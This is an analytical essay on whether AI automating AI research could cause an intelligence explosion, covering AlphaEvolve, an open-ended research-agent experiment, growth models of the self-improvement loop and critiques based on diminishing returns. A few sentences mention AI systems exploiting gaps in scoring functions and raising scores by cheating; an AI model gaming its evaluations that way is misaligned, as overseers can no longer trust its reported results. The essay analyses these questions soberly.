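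People also did an important part of the work. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a program can score the answers. Writing a good scoring function is often hard, because an expert may not notice a missing requirement until AlphaEvolve exploits the omission. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months refining their goals in this way. Google's chip designers checked the new circuit before it went into an upcoming chip, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve*.

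AlphaEvolve is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a machine that performs tasks cannot help design its successors. It is also much broader than a lawn mower. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. On matrix multiplication, it outperformed an earlier AI system that specialised in that problem.

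### Models that learn many tasks at once

A lawn mower's shape limits it to one job, whereas a single language model is trained on almost every subject and many kinds of tasks. This weakens the analogy, but it does not make language models equally good at everything. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" because it can tackle famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. He adds that it is nonetheless far better than GPT-3 at practically everything.

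Patel's explanation is that improvements in learning methods carry over from one subject to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Engineers developed the first reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and later ones are useful in many fields. If this continues, an AI that could only do AI research might still produce successors with broad abilities. The lawn-mower analogy obscures this possibility because improving a mower only makes it better at mowing.

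Better methods still need good data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. This could limit an AI that knows only AI research, since good data might have to come from doctors, lawyers and film editors. Patel answers that most of the gains came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. His evidence covers pre-training, where the raw text already exists. For many jobs, hardly anyone has recorded the work in enough detail for a model to practise on, and filtering cannot supply the missing detail.

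### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Patel (2026) also argues, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI is close to mastering AI research because it has already mastered a similar subject, mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high school competition, and in 2025 they won Olympiad gold. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, in 88 hours. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check an answer and a model can practise on many problems.

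Patel thinks AI research has similar checks. During pre-training, engineers set aside some text and measure how well the model predicts it, which involves no human opinion. He also suggests broader tests, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that the limitation would matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented the transformer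 two years earlier than they did, and many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as useful. If Douglas is right, a machine that persistently tried combinations of known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on X, argued that before a system can improve a score, someone has to choose one that it cannot raise by cheating. Wu said Patel had skipped this hard step, and that turning vague aims into such scores is "most of the game of making AGI". Patel answered that real improvements in learning show up on many different tests at once. Using many tests is a reasonable safeguard against a model that has only learned to exploit one, but it helps less with deciding which of twenty promising small experiments to include in a very expensive training run.

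Naam, who wrote his essay before Patel's appeared, agrees with much of this. He expects narrow superintelligence in "highly verifiable" fields, where machines can generate unlimited practice material and check it almost perfectly in software, without waiting for people or the physical world. Chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming qualify. But he denies that superhuman skill at mathematics automatically brings superhuman judgement elsewhere, and he notes that even the best models need far more training data than people and struggle to learn from experience. He also cites OpenAI data showing that models working unaided complete the company's own research tasks much less reliably than coding benchmarks would suggest.

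On Naam's definition, AI research is only partly like mathematics. Speeding up a routine, as AlphaEvolve did, meets his conditions almost completely. Finding a better training method meets them less well, because each attempt requires training a model, which is far slower than checking a proof and uses scarce chips. An AI can therefore get much less practice at it. A choice of research question may have no score until months later. Patel's comparison is persuasive for speeding up routines, weaker for finding training methods, and weakest for choosing research questions.

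### An experiment with open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the part of the job that can't be scored automatically. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An AI agent tried to answer each question without access to the paper, and some of the papers' authors graded the results. Because the findings were not public, the agent could not have looked them up or learned them in training.

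One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models can adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data starts receiving data unlike what it was trained on. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 worth of model use, computing time for experiments and full web access. Each could delegate work to other agents and submit its drafts to AI reviewers.

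The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the other a 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical trouble expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

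The agents failed at judgement. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but abandoned them after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. The agent in the personas study planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. They left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

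Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. This may have made them harsher, although the AI reviewers had similar complaints, which suggests the faults were real. The human authors had worked on their questions for months, and no human team attempted them in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so this mid-2026 result may not last.

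Brooks's distinction between performance and competence fits this outcome well. A person who could run hundreds of experiments without help would normally also notice that a test was too small to prove anything. But the experiment does not refute Patel, because Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If most of it consists of improving scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal. Good AI reviewers might even provide a score for open-ended work, since engineers could train research agents to satisfy them. It is unknown whether the reviewers are good enough, because although they criticised two bad papers, a reviewer that criticised everything would have done the same.

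### The objection that nobody knows how

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a broader objection in a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She argues that nobody knows what operations an AI would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than people, since if people knew, they would have built such a machine already. She concludes that expecting machines to build one soon is pure speculation, and that there is "no rational basis for concern".

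Her colleague at the institute, Olle Häggström, replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that the argument proves too much. People do not know the details of any technology that does not exist yet, so by the same reasoning they should never take a future technology seriously. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In August 1939 Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt in a letter about atomic weapons that nobody could yet build, and Häggström thinks it would be crazy to say that the warning had no rational basis.

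Häggström's reply defeats the argument in its general form. It does not show that AI will soon build machines smarter than people, and he does not claim it does. Szilard could point to a mechanism, the chain reaction, and a critic can fairly ask for a comparable one for AI.

Hattiangadi also assumes that a designer must know the necessary operations in advance. AlphaEvolve's engineers did not know how to multiply those matrices in 48 steps, but they could check a proposed method, and the search found one that worked. The team behind AlphaGo likewise built a program that played better than any of them could. A designer doesn't need to know the operations if there is a reliable test of success and enough computing power to search. Her objection is stronger where no such test exists, and there is no agreed test of whether an AI is generally smarter than people.

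### How far the analogy holds

The lawn-mower analogy is sound as a rule about evidence. The only good evidence that a system can do AI research is its performance on the kinds of work AI research involves. A gold medal in mathematics, a win at Go or a page of excellent code does not show that it can do AI research, still less everything else. On that work, AI in 2026 was strong at tasks that could be scored automatically and weak at deciding what to investigate and when to give up on an idea.

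The analogy fails as a prediction about AI because nobody uses a mower to design mowers, whereas AI companies deliberately train and use their models for AI research. A lathe is a closer comparison, since it makes parts for other lathes while a machinist decides what to make and checks the result. AlphaEvolve's users work with that system in roughly the same way. But lathe makers never planned to replace the machinist, while *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that every leading AI company has publicly set a goal of building agents that develop their own successors.

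## When a self-improvement loop accelerates and when it fades

Suppose an AI company hands all its research to AI, including choosing which questions to study, which AI in 2026 still does badly. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed for each improvement, and slows down if it grows more slowly. The time each round of improvement takes also limits how sharply progress can accelerate.

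### Yudkowsky and the chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013) gave this question its modern form in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he argued that the dispute depends on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using what it already has to improve itself. Economists had already modelled general speedups in growth, but he found almost no attempt to model smart minds that design smarter ones.

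He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

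Yudkowsky used k as a loose metaphor for the possible futures of AI. In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last, so millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and the economy moves to a faster rate of growth gradually enough that people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", k is far above 1, and an AI can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for new chip factories.

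Yudkowsky thought the explosion more likely, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence apparently did not need exponentially more effort. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could with its own hardware and software. The evolutionary comparison is weak evidence about engineering, since years of natural selection are a poor measure of research effort, and Yudkowsky calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified". He offered no value for k, but wanted researchers to write down explicit curves for the return on investment so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

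Later researchers have done this with a different quantity. A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. The question about AI is whether each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. Let R be the total research effort so far. The simplest model needs two assumptions.

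1. A = R^r. Each time total research doubles, efficiency doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling R quadruples A. If r is 0.7, doubling R raises A by only about 62 percent.
2. dR/dt = A. Research accumulates at a rate proportional to the number of AI researchers at work. With compute fixed and research fully automated, that number depends only on A.

Together they give dR/dt = R^r. If r is 1, research grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, that rate keeps rising, and R and A would become infinite at a finite date. If r is below 1, research keeps growing forever, but the percentage rate keeps falling.

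The threshold at 1 also makes sense without calculus. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one. At r = 1, the research needed and the number of researchers both double, so the time stays the same.

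Now suppose that the first doubling takes six months.

- At r = 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 71 percent as long. The doublings last 6, 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), which is about 20 months.
- At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, and they add up to about 55 months.
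- At r = 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer than the last. They last 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months, and the tenth takes more than seven years.

Small differences in r near the threshold have large effects. At r = 1.05 the asymptote would be more than 15 years away, and at 0.95 there would be none. Researchers would have to measure r very precisely to tell these cases apart.

### What the model leaves out

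In this model, better software only adds more AI researchers, each as clever as before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) therefore calls this process a "labour explosion" and notes that an explosion in intelligence itself still lacks a proper model. He regards this simple model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming cleverer.

Most of the other omissions make the loop look stronger than it would be. Twice as many researchers do twice as much in the model, but real researchers duplicate each other's work. The model's AI researchers need no chips for experiments and never wait for people. The model also keeps r constant, but r must eventually fall, reaching zero once the software is as good as it can be on the available chips. Finally, the model applies every improvement immediately, although building and training a new system takes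 time.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because r relates research to results regardless of who does the work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their roughest estimate compares efficiency gains across many kinds of algorithm with growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees, a stand-in for research effort. Efficiency on large datasets typically improved by 28 percent a year, while the jobs and degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, so r was around 4. Epoch AI made the estimates for narrower fields, and for computer vision it measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

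| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within limits | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the best guide to leading AI systems among the fields that Epoch studied. The range for r in computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values below 1, so the loop could fade even there. They add that in a preliminary Epoch analysis, r for language models was at least as high.

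They then adjust the estimates, most of which measure how much less compute it takes to train a system of a given standard. Better ways of using a trained model multiply those gains and might increase r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is therefore roughly 1 to 4. But researchers made the past discoveries while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and some of the discoveries may have depended on that growth, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed supply.

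The two ends of that range imply very different outcomes. If the first doubling takes six months, r = 0.5 makes each doubling take twice as long as the last, while r = 2 leads to an asymptote in 20 months. The adjustments that shift the range are also informed guesses, based on much less data than the original estimates. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" if compute is fixed and people do nothing to prevent it. The paper's evidence supports taking that possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

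An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. However, Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to steady exponential growth by restricting research when progress seemed too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### Loops through software, chip design and chip production

The model above covers only the software loop. Forethought's two hardware loops, in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them, would relax the model's assumption that compute is fixed. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note they describe as rough, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider separately whether each of the three loops would accelerate.

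On past figures, chip design has better returns than software. Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. He and Eth warn that these numbers may be somewhat too high. The estimates are also based on spending, which covers equipment as well as researchers' time, so they are not directly comparable with estimates based on the number of researchers.

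A high r does not make the chip design loop fast, because a new design helps AI research only after a factory has made the chips. Some improvements also need new factory equipment. Ord says a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, might take decades. In the chip production loop, building more of the same chip could give exponential growth, but doubling times would get shorter only if something else improved, such as the speed of construction.

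Rounds of the software loop also vary widely in length. Improving pre-training takes months, according to Ord, while rewriting the scaffolding, the ordinary program that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. But the shortest rounds affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffolding without changing the model would probably soon run out of useful changes to make.

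### Ord's result on generation time

Ord's main result concerns these delays. The simple model treats self-improvement as a smooth flow, whereas real AI systems improve in steps, each of which takes one generation time. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, although the threshold is 1 in both cases. An r of 2 in the model above corresponds to 1.5 in his.)

If the generation time is fixed, there can be no asymptote, however much each step adds. Only a finite number of steps can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but can never go below some minimum above zero.

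The case of r = 2, in which the smooth curve reaches infinity after about 20 months, shows the difference. Suppose the AI researchers benefit from their discoveries only when they build a new generation, which they do every three months, and the workforce stays the same size between generations. Efficiency starts at 1 and then changes as follows.

| Month | Efficiency in the smooth model | Efficiency with three-month generations |
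|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 68 | 12 |
| 21 | Past the asymptote | 28 |
| 24 | – | 88 |
| 27 | – | 500 |
| 30 | – | 9,100 |
| 33 | – | 2 million |

By month 21 the smooth model has broken down, while the version with generations has improved only 28-fold. In that version, the step from month 21 to month 24 roughly triples efficiency, and the step from month 30 to month 33 multiplies it by more than 200, but efficiency remains finite on every date.

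Ord thinks earlier work neglected this kind of growth. It is faster than any exponential, because the percentage gain per step keeps rising, but it has no asymptote. With a fixed generation time, it occurs whenever the gains are faster than exponential. In smooth models, it occurs only in a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. For example, suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because larger groups share ideas a little better. Then dA/dt = A × log A, and the solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil preferred this formula because it has no asymptote, and he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

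To get an asymptote back, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation lasts 12 months and each one after it lasts half as long as the last, they all fit into 24 months. Generations of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, where the *n*th lasts 12 ÷ *n* months, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote needs only generation times with a finite sum and gains with an infinite sum. The individual gains can even get smaller. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough, because their sum has no upper limit.

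Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. Ord credits a 1985 model of this kind to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the machines' speed can grow more slowly than by doubling every generation. It is enough for the *n*th generation to run *n*² times as fast as the first, but *n* times as fast is too slow.

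Fermi's pile also shows why the time per round matters. About 0.6 percent of its neutrons came out late, and the reaction needed them to keep growing. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled its output every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The multiplication per round would have been the same, but operators would not have had time to intervene.

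### Whether generation time can keep shrinking

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, so the three-month floor in the example reasonably describes present methods, but it isn't fixed. Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Repeating this indefinitely would bring training time towards zero. Developers could also improve existing models without retraining them, and fast progress would give them a strong reason to prefer short runs. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

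Ord doubts that anyone could shorten the whole round without limit, since each part seems to need some minimum time. His position is closer to Eth and Davidson's than it looks, because they do not claim that training time would ever reach zero, and he accepts that the software loop could shorten generations by a large factor. If a generation took three days instead of three months, progress would still not reach the asymptote, but there would be 30 times as many generations in a year.

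Ord's analysis also implies that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a self-improvement loop will reach an asymptote, because that depends on the loop's whole future course. Suppose that a capability score grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. On the usual economic model, rising growth rates imply an asymptote. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote. An estimate of r above 1 is still evidence that the loop is accelerating, though not that the acceleration will last. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times as well.

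### The case for the loop in September 2026

The most prominent recent case for the loop is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's work.

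They begin by estimating the size of the AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute for its models to produce about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, which the authors treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The authors put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million.

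The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computation to run than today's systems. Forethought had pointed out that they might need much more. If the first such system took thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The AI workforce could still grow as software improved, but it would not start out vastly larger than the human one.

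Chan and colleagues base their view of what happens after full automation on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 analysis of three areas of AI research. Its central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1.

From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate how soon the pace of progress would increase tenfold. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long better software currently takes to halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, compared with 40 at a constant pace. By then, progress that now takes a year would take five weeks.

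The averages behind this calculation are questionable. They imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, with r unchanged, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. That is still fast, so the conclusion depends much less on this assumption than on r staying near 1.4 while software improves several hundredfold on roughly the same chips.

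The paper gives several reasons to doubt that. Compute and research effort grew together in the past, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from having more chips. The transformer, for instance, greatly improves large training runs but does relatively little for small ones. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise r. The number of people who publish papers is also an imperfect measure of research effort, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Finally, economists have tested such models only on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

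Chan and colleagues also list scarce compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training as obstacles. They call the evidence mixed and say that the productivity gains from AI are still below the level needed for the loop to take off. They conclude that there is a coherent route to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence. This is a fair reading of estimates that centre above 1 and extend well below it, but the same estimates also fit a loop that fades, particularly if the growth of compute has inflated them.

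### An infinite limit and a large but finite burst

None of these researchers takes the infinite limit literally, any more than economists do in their growth models. The practical question is how far and how fast AI would improve before the model stops applying.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that the software loop must eventually level off, but puts the limit very far above current systems. Measured by computation, language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and the best possible software is probably far more efficient than a human brain. Forethought also sees no reason for the limit to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research, since people were merely the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

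A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings. It applies to learning, while the simple model counts running copies, but it can serve as an example of a distant ceiling. The table shows how long reaching that ceiling takes if the first doubling takes six months. The last column also assumes that each doubling requires a new generation, which takes at least three months.

| r | 17 doublings with no minimum generation time | 17 doublings with a three-month minimum |
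|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 months | 55 months |
| 1.2 | 47 months | 60 months |
| 1 | 8.5 years | 8.5 years |
| 0.7 | About 220 years | About 220 years |

At r = 2 with no minimum generation time, the loop reaches this ceiling less than two days before the asymptote. The ceiling therefore makes the gain finite but barely changes the date. Adding the minimum generation time nearly triples the wait. It also brings the r = 2 and r = 1.2 cases within a few months of each other, because in both the doubling time soon falls to three months and stays there. If a single generation could achieve more than one doubling, as in the earlier example with three-month steps, the wait at r = 2 would be about 33 months.

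Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generations, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, then levels off as the improvements run out. Growth could level off before reaching the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network might be well below the best possible AI, and a system might lack the data to learn some skills however efficient it became.

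Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that never failed at a certain kind of task would have an infinite score, but this would only mean that its success rate was 100 percent. Ord applies the same caution to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of computer work in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

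Estimates of the likely burst are much smaller than the asymptotes suggest. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in 2025 Davidson thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years in one was possible. Those estimates come from a model that is fuller than the one above and includes both the returns to research and the constraints that eventually stop the loop.

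A burst like this does not require r to be above 1. Moving from a few thousand human researchers to a much larger AI workforce would speed up research once, even if progress slowed from then on. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the switch to full automation cuts the first doubling of software to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the loop is fading, but the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that very roughly with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also depends on new chips and higher spending. In Ord's example, which has no feedback, AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed never rises again, so each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

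## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The simple model of the loop assumes that r stays constant and that its AI researchers never run short of chips, data or work they can do. Critics of the intelligence explosion reject one or both assumptions. Some expect improvements to become harder to find so quickly that the loop dies out. Others expect the loop to stall because some essential input is scarce. Either kind of objection might rule out an explosion, or only slow it down or end it sooner, and critics do not always separate these outcomes.

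### Ideas that get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Across various industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

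In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The fish that are easy to catch go first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, produced fewer than one.

Yet chips kept improving exponentially, because the industry kept adding researchers. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the other fields that Bloom and colleagues examined also kept up their pace while the number of researchers grew rapidly. Automation could add research effort much faster than hiring did.

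The figures for Moore's law are encouraging for the loop. Thorstad gives an 18-fold increase in research effort between 1971 and 2014, which is about four doublings. Over the same period, chip density doubled about 21 times, assuming a doubling every two years. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, or an r of about 5. This estimate is crude but far above the threshold of 1.

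The loop can accelerate even as research productivity falls. In the simple model, improvements get harder to find even when r is above 1, but the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty does. Diminishing returns would prevent an explosion only if ideas got harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew, and Bloom and colleagues do not show that this is true of AI.

Part of the fall in productivity may also come from a decline in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt, in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimates from American data for 1960 to 2021 that the expansion of research drew in less able people, which lowered average ability by 37 to 53 percent and accounts for the same proportion of the decline in productivity. AI would avoid this problem, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean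 for Science to Slow Down?*, writes that the White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities, while many economists think that discoveries have become harder to make.

Thorstad grants that AI would cope better than people with a huge stock of existing knowledge. But he replies that easy ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, and that this affects any researcher who works on it. This is right, and even a small decline in productivity becomes large when repeated over many rounds, which limits how long an intelligence explosion can last.

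It is also uncertain whether copies of an AI can replace a growing human workforce. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. He admits that the experimental data are sparse. If the pattern holds, a company with millions of AI researchers could make little more progress on its hardest problem than one with far fewer.

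### Growth that has to last

More broadly, Thorstad argues that defenders of what he calls the singularity hypothesis have not supported their assumptions about growth. The hypothesis requires machines' general intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above the human level. Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most defenders therefore assume that intelligence approaches infinity within a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

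A growth curve can fit past data and still fail to predict the future. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the singularity hypothesis need evidence that growth will stay high through many rounds of improvement, not just at the start.

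Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. He adds that physical limits eventually end rapid growth. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

These points count heavily against confident predictions of godlike machines, and they rightly put the burden of proof on the people making them. They count for less against a large but limited burst. Thorstad himself says that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Ten years of AI progress in one, which Davidson considers possible, would be a bigger advance than a hop but much smaller than the one Thorstad argues against. In the population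 example, growth slowed because families chose to have fewer children, and AI companies have shown no similar wish for fewer AI researchers.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess programs as an example of diminishing returns in a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

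Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. The speed of progress would then rise only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. A machine whose intelligence went from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on some scale would improve its successors only twice as fast. Intelligence after time T would grow roughly as T × log T, barely faster than linear growth. Felten said nobody knows whether machine design behaves this way, but he found it very plausible and thought believers in a Singularity had to explain why it would not.

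The argument relies on Elo being, as Felten put it, the "natural measure" of chess skill. But the Elo scale is defined to be logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade would have odds of 10 to 1 against its version from ten years earlier, 100 to 1 against its version from twenty years earlier, and 1,000 to 1 against its version from thirty years earlier. Its progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how good the program would be at designing another program.

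Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computation brought only linear gains. He invited critics to supply plausible measures that rise exponentially, and said nobody had. The time horizon measure that METR introduced after he wrote is now an obvious candidate. It doesn't settle the argument either, because rescaling a measure of this kind can turn exponential growth into linear growth, or the reverse.

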